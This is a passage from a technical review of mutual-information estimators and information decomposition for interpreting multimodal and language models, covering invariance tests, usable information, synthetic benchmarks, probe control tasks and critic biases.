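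True mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations, which gives a simple test for an estimator. Suppose an image vector has two independent coordinates. One is 1 or −1 depending on whether the lamp is on, and the other is 2 or −2 depending on which of two rooms the picture shows. The vector carries exactly 1 bit about the lamp. The table shows how multiplying either coordinate by 100 affects three methods. Each coordinate has a gap between its two values, and the HSIC bandwidth is the larger gap, so it grows with the scale of the data.

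| Quantity | As stored | Lamp × 100 | Room × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True information about the lamp (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After K-means with two clusters (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After PCA that keeps 95% of the variance (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HSIC with the lamp's state | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.000003 |

All three methods favour the coordinate with the larger gap, so a large enough gap between the rooms hides the lamp.

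Standardising every coordinate to the same variance would solve the problem in this example, but not if the two features were stored along diagonal directions. Whitening, which equalises the variance in all directions, handles any invertible linear change, but it also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise. Neither method handles nonlinear changes.

No useful estimator can give the same answer after every invertible transformation of the vectors. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any set of distinct points to any other arrangement, so it can swap the vectors while leaving their labels in place. Shuffling the data does the same thing, so an estimator unaffected by every such map would give real and shuffled data the same score. Every useful estimator must therefore favor some coordinate systems over others, and this preference is part of its inductive bias.

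Each of these transformations acts within one source, so each source's relation to the target stays the same and the Bertschinger decomposition doesn't change either. When a transformation mixes the sources, even a perfect estimator should give a different answer.

The switch from horizontal and vertical positions to polar coordinates, mentioned in the first section, is an example. Liang and colleagues used two round Gaussian clouds of points, one per label, on opposite sides of the origin. Their angle $\theta$ picks out a line through the origin, and a signed distance $r$ gives a point's position along it. The angle alone carries no information about the label, because opposite points lie on the same line.

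The contrast is greatest when the centres lie on the horizontal axis. The horizontal position then contains all the information about the label, and all of it is unique. In polar coordinates, the sign of $r$ shows only whether the point is above or below the axis, which is unrelated to the label. Neither $r$ nor $\theta$ is informative alone, but together they recover the point, so the same information is entirely synergistic.

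A researcher can use this distinction to interpret an unstable score. If multiplying one coordinate of the image vector by 100 changes the synergy, the estimator caused the change. If the synergy changes between two layers, attention may instead have mixed the sources.

### Usable information

A different response to these problems is to stop aiming for mutual information. The argument has four steps:

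1. Mutual information counts everything that any procedure could extract, however difficult the extraction is.
2. Whatever reads a network's activations, such as the next layer or a classifier, has limited abilities.
3. Every estimator already limits what it can extract from finite data.
4. A researcher should therefore choose the limit openly and make it part of the quantity being measured.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) developed this position and supports the first step with the example of encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader cannot use it. The shuffling argument above supports the third step. The conclusion is harder to accept, because it replaces one quantity with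 many.

The definition starts with a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor $f$ assigns probabilities to $Y$, either from an input $x$ or from no input, written $\varnothing$. The usable information is the improvement in the best achievable log loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

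The family $\mathcal V$ must allow predictors to ignore the input, so that access to the input never makes the best prediction worse and the value is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the value equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the value is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

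Usable information can be calculated for a single sample, which mutual information estimators usually can't do. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which calls the measure "observer-relative", notes that this pointwise value can be negative. Suppose a predictor has learned that the feature from the first section agrees with an evenly split answer nine times in ten. When the feature agrees, the predictor raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 90%, which is worth 0.85 bits. When it disagrees, the predictor lowers that probability to 10%, which is worth −2.32 bits. The average over all samples is 0.53 bits, the same as the mutual information.

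Processing can increase usable information. In the XOR example with inputs coded as 1 and −1, logistic regression extracts 0 bits from $(x_1,x_2)$ but can extract the full bit from $(x_1x_2,x_2)$. The change from the first pair to the second is invertible, so the mutual information is 1 bit for both. Xu and colleagues describe such increases as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality applies only to mutual information.

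A deterministic layer can't add Shannon information about the label, but it can make the label easier to read. Usable information measures that improvement, which makes it suitable for studying networks. It can still depend on scale, though. Logistic regression with unrestricted weights can undo the multiplication by 100, but a model family with a limit on the size of its weights may not be able to.

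The measure also has a sampling guarantee. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error is at most a term for the complexity of the family plus

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $B$ limits the size of the log probabilities. With 10,000 samples, 90% confidence and no predicted probability below 1%, this term is 0.23 nats, about a third of the entropy of an even yes/no answer. The guarantee is loose, but the required sample size does not grow exponentially with the information as it does for mutual information.

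The guarantee assumes that the researcher finds the best predictor in the family on the sample. This is realistic for logistic regression, but neural network training can stop at a worse predictor, so the result also depends on the optimiser, the stopping rule and the starting weights. Calling BATCH's output usable information therefore doesn't fix its problem with a weak single-source classifier. Declaring the family makes one part of the inductive bias explicit, but the training procedure can add more.

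A decomposition requires choosing a family for the image, one for the question and one for the pair. If the pair's family can only add up evidence from the two sources, like the additive critic in the previous section, the XOR synergy is zero by definition.

The main objection is that the choice of predictor family can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A stores the answer so that a linear predictor gets it right nine times in ten, and no other predictor does better. Model B stores two bits whose XOR is the answer. With a linear family, A has 0.53 bits of usable information and B has 0. With a family of small neural networks, A still has 0.53 bits but B has 1. Both rankings are correct for their families, and nothing in the definition favors either one.

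Xu and colleagues regard explicit assumptions as "a feature instead of a bug". That is a fair defence when the purpose determines the family of predictors, for example when a linear classifier will use the activations. In a study of what a model has learned, no later use determines the family, so researchers have to choose one, as they do with probes. They can report results for several families, from linear predictors to larger networks, and check whether the ranking of the models stays the same.

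## Tests on data whose true answer is known

Nobody knows the true decomposition of a vision-language model, so researchers can't check an estimate of it. With synthetic data, they choose the rule that produces the label, so they can work out the true answer in advance. The check is only as reliable as that answer, and some published reference values are less certain than they look.

### CVX and BATCH on the same data

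Liang and colleagues ran both of their estimators on OR, AND and XOR of two fair bits. CVX and BATCH returned the exact values for all three. OR has the same decomposition as AND. The results show that both search procedures work, but tests on single bits check little else. The full count table has only eight cells, so CVX doesn't need clusters and BATCH's classifiers can memorize every input.

The harder test uses 50-dimensional Gaussian vectors. One vector is private to the first source, one is private to the second, and both sources share a third. A fixed transformation mixes the first private vector with the shared one to produce $X_1$, and another mixes the second private vector with the shared one to produce $X_2$. The label depends on some of these vectors, or on half of their dimensions. The table shows six of the ten datasets, with the parts in the order $R$ / $U_1$ / $U_2$ / $S$,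 in bits.

| The label depends on | Reference | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vector | 0.58 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.16 / 0 / 0 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.02 / 0.02 / 0 |
| First private vector | 0 / 0.56 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.16 / 0 / 0.05 | 0 / 0.30 / 0 / 0 |
| Second private vector | 0 / 0 / 0.54 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0.17 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 / 0.30 / 0 |
| Both private vectors | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0 / 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.15 |
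| Both private vectors, half the shared one | 0.18 / 0 / 0 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0 / 0 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.10 |
| Half the second private vector, half the shared one | 0.21 / 0 / 0.21 / 0 | 0.03 / 0 / 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0 / 0.06 / 0 |

On the four datasets meant to contain a single kind of information, both estimators give that kind the highest value, but it is only a quarter to a little over half of the reference value. On mixed datasets, the ranking can also be wrong. In the last row, CVX gives synergy the highest value, although the reference value for synergy is zero.

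CVX returns 0.05 bits of synergy on all five datasets whose reference synergy is zero, while BATCH returns 0 on all five. Liang and colleagues attribute the 0.05 bits to random noise in the labels. But noise that is independent of the inputs lowers the total information and can't create synergy in the exact decomposition, so the 0.05 bits must come from the finite sample or from the clustering. A cluster number for $X_1$ mixes private and shared content, and the cluster number for $X_2$ can help separate them, which counts as synergy. Shuffling the labels would distinguish the two explanations, because it keeps the sampling error but removes the effect of this mixing.

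The sizes are harder to judge because the reference values are estimates. Liang and colleagues took the test accuracies on these datasets, between 67% and 75%, and converted them into totals of 0.42 to 0.59 bits with a bound by Feder and Merhav. However, the same accuracy can correspond to different amounts of information. Suppose the label is yes or no with equal probability, and the best possible predictor is right 75% of the time. If every answer has a 75% chance of being right, the inputs carry 0.19 bits. If half the answers are certain and the rest are guesses, the inputs carry 0.50 bits, the most this accuracy allows. On the first four datasets, the CVX parts add up to about 0.2 bits and the BATCH parts to between 0.30 and 0.33. Both totals are possible for such a label, while a reference of 0.58 bits would require a better predictor than the one they trained.

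The reference split is also doubtful where the label depends on both private vectors. Liang and colleagues count all the information in that dataset as synergy because it takes both sources to produce the label, but their definition of synergy doesn't imply this. Suppose the label is the sign of a noisy sum of one Gaussian number from each source, with enough noise to limit the best possible accuracy to 75%. Each source alone then carries 0.13 bits about the label, and the two together carry 0.28. The sources relate to the label identically, so neither has unique information, and the exact decomposition is 0.13 bits of redundancy and 0.15 bits of synergy. For the actual dataset, BATCH estimated 0.11 bits of redundancy and 0.15 bits of synergy. If the labels in that dataset follow a rule similar to the noisy sum, these estimates are nearly correct and the reference split is wrong.

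This comparison doesn't extend to real data. In their main table of real datasets, Liang and colleagues applied CVX to four and BATCH to four others. On VQA 2.0, the exception described earlier, the two estimates of synergy differ by a factor of 30.

Liang and colleagues compared the estimates for six of these datasets with human judgement. Three annotators rated 50 examples from each dataset on a scale from 0 to 5, and the highest-rated part matched the highest estimate on four of the six. The comparison does not test the estimates' overall size, because the researchers rescaled the ratings to add up to the estimator's own total. Even when the highest part matches, the individual values can differ. For AV-MNIST, which pairs pictures of digits with sound, the rescaled ratings were 0.57 for redundancy and 0.61 for information unique to the picture, but the CVX estimates were 0.10 and 0.97.

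### Tests that almost any score would pass

Amit and colleagues also began with logical rules, but they plotted the results as bars without printing the values. For AND, they wrongly expect unique information, as noted in the first section, and "little redundancy", although redundancy makes up 0.31 of the 0.81 bits. An estimator therefore can't match both their description and the definition.

Their second test applies five rules to two independent Gaussian inputs and reports each input's share of the unique information. For the weighted sums, the minimum rule for Gaussian data assigns no unique information to the weaker input, $X_1$. The exact share of $X_1$ is therefore 0% whenever the weight on $X_2$ exceeds 1, even at 1.01.

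| Rule | Exact share of $X_1$ | Exact share of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1+X_2$ | undefined (0/0) | undefined (0/0) |
| $X_1\times X_2$ | undefined (0/0) | undefined (0/0) |
| $X_1+10X_2$ | 0% | 100% |
| $X_1+100X_2$ | 0% | 100% |
| $X_2$ | 0% | 100% |

Amit and colleagues report a 50/50 split for the sum and the product. Any measure that treats its two inputs alike would give that result, and so would a program that ignored the data and always printed 50/50. The weighted rules are more useful because they can detect such a program. But they can't confirm that the score responds gradually to a modality's influence, as a reader of a 57/43 split would assume, because the exact score jumps from undefined to 0/100 as soon as the weights differ.

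### Where nearest neighbours win and where networks do

Tests of plain mutual information are far more extensive, and they matter here because every decomposition uses mutual information estimates. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) compared nine estimators on 40 tasks with 10,000 samples each. They started from Gaussian and Student distributions, whose mutual information has a formula, and then stretched, bent or rolled up each variable separately with maps that leave the mutual information unchanged.

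Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most strongly correlated pairs of directions and applies the Gaussian formula to them, performed best on Gaussian data. It failed when the data were transformed into a spiral. The nearest-neighbour estimator KSG was accurate in low and moderate dimensions and often needed few samples. Histograms and one kernel-based method failed once the two variables had four or more dimensions in total.

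KSG underestimates mutual information when only a few coordinates matter. In one set of tasks, two pairs of coordinates had a correlation of 0.8 and all the others were noise, so the true value was 1.02 nats whatever the number of dimensions. KSG returned about 70% of the true value with five dimensions on each side, and about 10% with 25, where the 23 irrelevant coordinates largely determine which samples are neighbours. The trained critics stayed close to the true value because a network can learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates.

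Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger found in *Estimating Mutual Information* that KSG averages zero when two variables are independent. This is useful, but it means that when KSG misses information, the result looks the same as if there were none. If an image vector stored the state of the lamp in two of its thousands of coordinates, KSG could return an estimate near zero, as if the image were irrelevant.

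Critics also struggle when the information is spread thinly. In a related experiment with ten dimensions per side, they couldn't recover all of the 1 nat spread across ten weakly related pairs. Every estimator had trouble with Student distributions, where much of the dependence lies in rare extreme values. Shortening the tails helped, but the estimates were still much less accurate than on comparable Gaussian data.

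The newest of these benchmarks uses images rather than formulas. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) pairs different images of the same class, so that the class is all the two images share. With ten equally common classes, the true mutual information is 2.3 nats, and weaker pairings give smaller values. The table shows the range of errors, in nats, over true values from 0 to 2.3. The CIFAR-10 columns use compressed vectors from a ResNet, an image network, while the last column uses raw pixels from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

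| Estimator | CIFAR-10, 16 dimensions | CIFAR-10, 512 dimensions | MNIST, 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0–0.01 | Too slow | Too slow |
| MINE | 0–0.02 | 0–0.05 | 0–0.40 |
| NWJ | 0–0.03 | 0–0.05 | 0–1.36 |
| InfoNCE | 0–0.03 | 0–0.03 | Too slow |
| MINDE-C | 0.07–0.23 | Unstable | 0.06–0.51 |

MINDE-C belongs to a newer family of estimators based on diffusion models. It trains a network to remove noise from $X$, both with and without $Y$ as an input, and estimates the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ from the difference between the network's two outputs.

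KSG matched or beat every trained estimator on the 16-dimensional vectors. At 512 dimensions, only the critics gave usable values. The critics failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, although a sufficiently flexible critic could in principle learn the compression. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators, and suggest that KSG applied to the output of a strong feature extractor could rival those estimators.

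The diffusion estimator does best when the true value is very large, which it never is for multiple-choice answers. On 64-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 128 nats, MINDE-C estimated about 100, far more than InfoNCE can. When the coordinates were uniform instead of Gaussian but had the same dependence, it estimated only about 50.

### The number of dimensions that matter

Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, found that critics stayed accurate on vectors with as many as 10,000 dimensions, although the results above seem to suggest that high dimensions are a serious obstacle. They also paired items of the same class. A random picture of a 0 or a 1 shares exactly 1 bit with another picture of the same digit, and four such pictures side by side give 4 bits. To get a fraction of a bit, they let the second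 picture show the wrong digit with some probability. If that probability is 10%, the pair shares 0.53 bits. They did the same with sentence vectors from BERT, a language model.

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain why the number of coordinates can matter so little. They passed a smaller set of hidden variables through a fixed random network to produce 500-dimensional $X$ and $Y$ that shared 4 bits of information, and varied how many hidden variables carried those bits.

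| Hidden variables | Bits per hidden pair | Result with an InfoNCE critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | Close to 4 bits with a few hundred samples |
| 100 | 0.04 | Well below 4 bits, even with 100,000 samples |
| 500 | 0.008 | No meaningful estimate with 100,000 samples |

The observed vectors have 500 dimensions in every row, so the difference comes from the number of hidden dimensions. According to Abdelaleem and colleagues, the required sample size grows with the square of that number. The critic's compressed version of each source must also have at least as many dimensions as there are hidden ones, or the critic misses part of the information at any sample size.

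A problem with few hidden variables can still require many samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues also paired images of rotated digits with other images of the same digit against a noisy background. Each pair shared only the digit's identity, which amounts to 3.3 bits of information. With 16,384 samples, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. They expect an underestimate below about 4,000 samples, and attribute the need for more samples to the clustered structure of the data.

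Lee and Rhee chose data whose class a simple classifier can identify almost without error, because otherwise they couldn't be sure of the true information value. They fine-tuned BERT on the class label, then used the critics to estimate how much information its vectors carry about that same label. Fine-tuning had already made the label easy to read from these vectors, which isn't true of every layer in a model.

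They ran critics on different layers of ResNet-50 and got accurate estimates only for the upper layers. By the data-processing inequality, the true curve across layers is flat wherever the upper layers keep the full class information, so any slope in the estimated curve there comes from the estimator. A researcher who plots attribution against depth could easily mistake such a slope for a stage of processing in the model.

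### The critic can change the ranking

Critics differ in size and design, so a method may do well on a benchmark because its settings happen to suit the test, rather than because the method is better. Foresti and colleagues varied the width of the critic's hidden layers and the number of samples, and averaged the error in nats over several one-dimensional distributions.

| Samples | MINE, width 16 | InfoNCE, width 16 | MINE, width 128 | InfoNCE, width 128 |
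|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.16 |
| 500 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 1.51 | 1.14 | 1.50 | 1.07 |

MINE is more accurate with 100 samples and InfoNCE with 10,000, whatever the network width. With 500 samples, the two are similarly accurate when the networks are narrow, but MINE is clearly better when they are wide. Foresti and colleagues conclude that network size hardly affects accuracy, which is fair for the larger samples but not for InfoNCE on the smallest ones. Lee and Rhee likewise found that larger critics weren't reliably more accurate, and that no single estimator was best across Gaussian data, images and text.

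The ranking of estimators can also change with the amount of information. Abdelaleem and colleagues compared InfoNCE with SMILE, which limits the effect of extreme critic scores on the Donsker-Varadhan formula. When the true value was 4 bits, both estimators reached it. When it was 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped near 7, its ceiling for batches of 128, while SMILE rose far above 8 as the sample grew. Making the critic's internal vectors random and penalising unneeded detail in them corrected SMILE's estimate.

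### Consistency checks without a true value

Some properties of mutual information must hold on any data, so a researcher can test them on real activations. Song and Ermon, who also developed SMILE, proposed such self-consistency tests for image data in 2020. As Czyż and colleagues describe them, the tests check three things:

- The estimate is zero for independent variables.
- Processing a variable doesn't raise the estimate.
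- The information in independent pairs adds up.

Joining two unrelated image pairs into one large pair should double the estimate. Damaging an image step by step should lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

According to Lee and Rhee, Song and Ermon found that all the estimators they tested were inaccurate on images. Lee and Rhee call this finding potentially misleading because the tests have no true value to compare the estimates with. Their objection is fair for claims about the size of the error, but failing a test still proves that something is wrong. MIST, the pretrained estimator from the section on trained methods, failed two such tests.

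Passing is much weaker evidence, because an estimator that always returned half the true value, or always returned zero, would pass all three tests. WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, may have returned zero throughout the 16-dimensional CIFAR-10 test, since its error exactly equalled the true value at every level.

Abdelaleem and colleagues check whether the sample is large enough by splitting the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten. They repeat the estimate on each part and plot the result against the number of parts. A flat line suggests that the sample is large enough. A straight slope lets them extrapolate to unlimited data, and they treat a curve as a failed estimate. With only 256 samples of the 500-dimensional data, the method gave a value close to the true 4 bits.

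Their procedure stops training when the estimate on held-out pairs peaks, then reports the estimate on the training pairs at that point. They argue that the held-out estimate is too low on average, and their tests support this. But memorisation inflates the training estimate somewhat, so when applying the procedure to real activations, it would be sensible to also run the whole procedure on shuffled pairs, where the answer should be zero.

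The plot can't show whether a critic has the wrong form. On XOR, the additive critic described earlier would produce a flat line at 0 and pass the check, so a decomposition needs its own test. One option is to use the same activations as both sources. The correct result is then pure redundancy, and any synergy or unique information comes from the estimator. K-means with a different random start for each copy could easily fail this test, because it would group the same vectors differently in each copy.

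### From synthetic data to model activations

An estimate can be accurate even with thousands of dimensions. Accuracy depends more on how many of them carry the relation and how easily a network can extract it, and neither is known in advance for a layer of a vision-language model. With a few thousand image-question pairs, an accurate estimate is plausible if about ten hidden variables carry the relation. If a hundred variables carry it, the estimate would need roughly a hundred times as many samples.

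An estimator can be accurate enough for measuring mutual information but not for decomposing it. An error of 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, is small compared with the 2.3 nats of a ten-class label. But on UR-FUNNY, a dataset for detecting humour in video, BATCH estimates the four parts of the decomposition as 0.03, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.08 bits. An error of 0.07 bits in any of the underlying estimates could change their order.

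Wen and colleagues list standardised evaluation among the field's open problems. Lee and Rhee's method could be used to test decompositions on realistic vectors. A researcher would sample an image of a 0 or a 1 and, independently, a positive or negative film review, then set the target to the XOR of the two classes. As long as the classes can be read from the vectors, the exact answer is 1 bit of synergy and nothing else, regardless of the number of dimensions. Replacing XOR with AND would test redundancy as well.

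The model would have to process the picture and the review separately. If the review's positions could attend to the picture, they might encode both classes, and the exact answer would change from 1 bit of synergy to 1 bit unique to the text.

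## Control experiments on probes and learned explainers

Researchers can test a trained probe or explainer even though there is no known correct answer for a real model's activations. They usually remove one possible source of its success, by changing the labels, the model or the pairing, and then retrain it.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

The best-known control comes from work on probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen activations. By 2019, probes could predict parts of speech from language models' activations with about 97% accuracy. This could mean either that the activations encoded parts of speech or that the probe had learned them from its own training examples.

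*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real ones, with similar frequencies. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe can predict the tag only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The activations came from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

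| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network is far better at learning random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, doesn't help here.

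On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on random ones. Hewitt and Liang still see a case for using a hidden layer on this task, because a simpler bilinear probe scored only 89.0%.

The large network also often mislabelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up signs of plurality and signs of a name separately and then combined them. If so, the network made a distinction that the model had not made, and an estimator can create synergy in the same way.

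### What the random-label score depends on

Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get more help from word identity, which is easier to read there.

This explanation also implies a weakness in the control, because random-tag accuracy isn't a property of the probe alone if it varies with how easily the word can be recovered from a layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that prompts the language model instead of adding a classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite.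 The paper therefore questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe predict random labels.

Probe experiments on current language models also need to control for the prompt, because the same sentence has different activations under different prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues, as its title states, that a probe's direction depends on the prompt. Testing the probe under a new prompt would reveal this dependence, which a random-label control under a single prompt would miss.

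Random labels could also test a synergy score. Suppose the lamp pictures show ten rooms and the questions come in ten wordings. A researcher assigns yes or no at random to each of the 100 combinations. Room and wording together then give roughly 1 bit of information about the label, and almost all of it is synergy. The studied model was not trained to compute this random rule. If an estimator finds as much synergy for it as for the real answers, the score shows only that the activations record both inputs.

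### Is a stronger probe a better estimate?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between an activation $X$ and a tag $Y$. If the probe assigns the tag a probability $q(Y\mid X)$, then

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;H(Y)-\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid X)\big]$$

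The gap is the KL divergence between the true tag probabilities and the probe's, averaged over activations. A more accurate $q$ always narrows the gap, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, regardless of the probe's size. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the ideal solution to a random-tag task is a look-up table, so selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

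They use a control function instead of random labels. The function strips the context from an activation and leaves only the word. The gain is the information in the full activation minus the information in the word. They measured this gain for BERT, another language model from 2018, in 11 languages, using fastText vectors (one fixed vector per word) as the control. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data.

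| Language | Entropy of the tags (bits) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The gain was positive in only five languages. A true gain can't be negative, because a BERT activation determines its word (assuming, as the paper does, that no two activations coincide). Sampling error aside, the Turkish result means that the BERT probe missed at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did, even after a search over 50 networks. Subtracting one probe's estimate from another's can cause the same error in a decomposition, where a weak single-source classifier creates false synergy.

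Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for strong probes also undermines itself. If every sentence produces different activations, those activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the text does, so a perfect probe would measure the language and reveal nothing about BERT. They conclude that research should study how easily information can be extracted, and name usable information as a possible definition of this ease.

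The two positions concern different questions. A strong probe measures what can be determined from the activations, but researchers usually use attribution to find out what the model itself computed, and a higher probe score can't show that.

### Counting the cost of the rule

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep large probes but penalize them for what they have to learn. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit every label, including the bits that account for the probe itself.

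One version, the online code, works as follows:

1. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
2. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They retrain on the larger set and continue, roughly doubling the data each time, until the receiver has everything.

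The later blocks take few bits to encode if the probe can learn a rule from a few examples, but many if it has to memorise words, because new words keep appearing. The other version, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The codelengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

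| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Labelling about 950,000 words from layer 1 takes 0.10 bits per word for the real tags and 0.54 for the random ones, a much clearer difference than in the accuracies. The codelength comparison was also more stable across probe designs. For layer 0, random tags had the higher accuracy in eight of ten designs, but the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

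Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong in those eight cases. That is a little harsh, because a word embedding determines the random tag, whereas the real tag can depend on context that layer 0 lacks. Accuracy measures what the probe can eventually recover, while codelength also reflects how much the probe had to learn.

The controls give different rankings of ELMo's two contextual layers. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, but the code for the real part-of-speech tags is shorter at layer 1. Selectivity rises when words become harder to recognise, even if parts of speech are no easier to read.

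Voita and Titov also replaced every ELMo weight above the word embeddings with random values. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, layer 1 of the trained network scored 97.8% and the random network 95.7%. Their online codes took 192 and 294 thousand bits respectively, compared with 462 thousand for the embeddings alone, so random mixing of neighbouring words achieved 62% of the trained network's saving. Across the seven tasks, the trained network had the shorter code in every comparison except one. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8 thousand bits), while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

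Description length would not reveal a probe that combines the lamp's state with the question itself, because XOR is a short rule that a probe can learn with only a few hidden units and a modest number of examples.

### Critics and the representations they favour

A critic biases training toward some encodings even when the true mutual information can't change. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* by training encoders on handwritten digits. One encoder received the top half of each image and another received the bottom half, and training maximised an InfoNCE or NWJ estimate of the information between their outputs. A linear classifier then predicted the digit from the top half's encoding. On raw pixels, it was about 85% accurate.

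In the cleanest experiment, both encoders were invertible by construction, so the true information between the halves was the same at every training step. An exact estimate would have stayed constant, but the estimates rose during training, as did the classifier's accuracy. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same invertible design to make the digits hard to classify, and accuracy fell well below its level on raw pixels. Because the true information stayed the same in both cases, it cannot explain these changes.

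They next compared critics. A network that took both encodings together gave a higher NWJ bound than a simple bilinear critic, but its encodings barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear critic had the lowest bound and the most useful encodings. (With InfoNCE, all the critics came close to the maximum, so that estimator says little about tightness.)

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the estimate at 2 or 4 nats and changed the encoder. Convolutional encoders, which apply the same small filters across the image, clearly beat fully connected ones, although both reached about 94% when trained directly on digit labels. At least on this small dataset, the architecture of the encoder and critic explained the usefulness of the encodings better than the tightness of the bound.

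These experiments trained the representation, but attribution leaves it frozen, so they don't measure the error in an attribution score. The closest equivalent for frozen activations is the test with invertible transformations described earlier.

Tschannen and colleagues also found that the choice of negative pairs can push an estimate above the true mutual information. InfoNCE is a lower bound only if the samples in a batch are independent. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each the sum of two Gaussian parts with equal variance, one shared by the whole batch and one specific to the sample. The shared parts of $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of −0.9, and the sample-specific parts have a correlation of 0.9. These correlations cancel over the whole dataset, so the mutual information is zero. Within a batch, only the sample-specific parts vary, so $X$ and $Y$ are positively correlated and a critic can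 produce an estimate above zero even on fresh data.

The same could happen if each batch contained many questions about one image. Shuffling across the whole dataset wouldn't reveal the error, because it breaks up the groups as well as the pairs.

### A label hidden in the mask

A learned explainer is a network that picks out the inputs responsible for a prediction. *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced one called L2X, which looks for the subset of inputs with the most mutual information with the model's output. INVASE, from 2019, has a similar design. Both train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input $x$ and produces a mask $s$, and a predictor sees only the unmasked inputs, $m(x,s)$, and tries to predict $y$. In INVASE, training maximises

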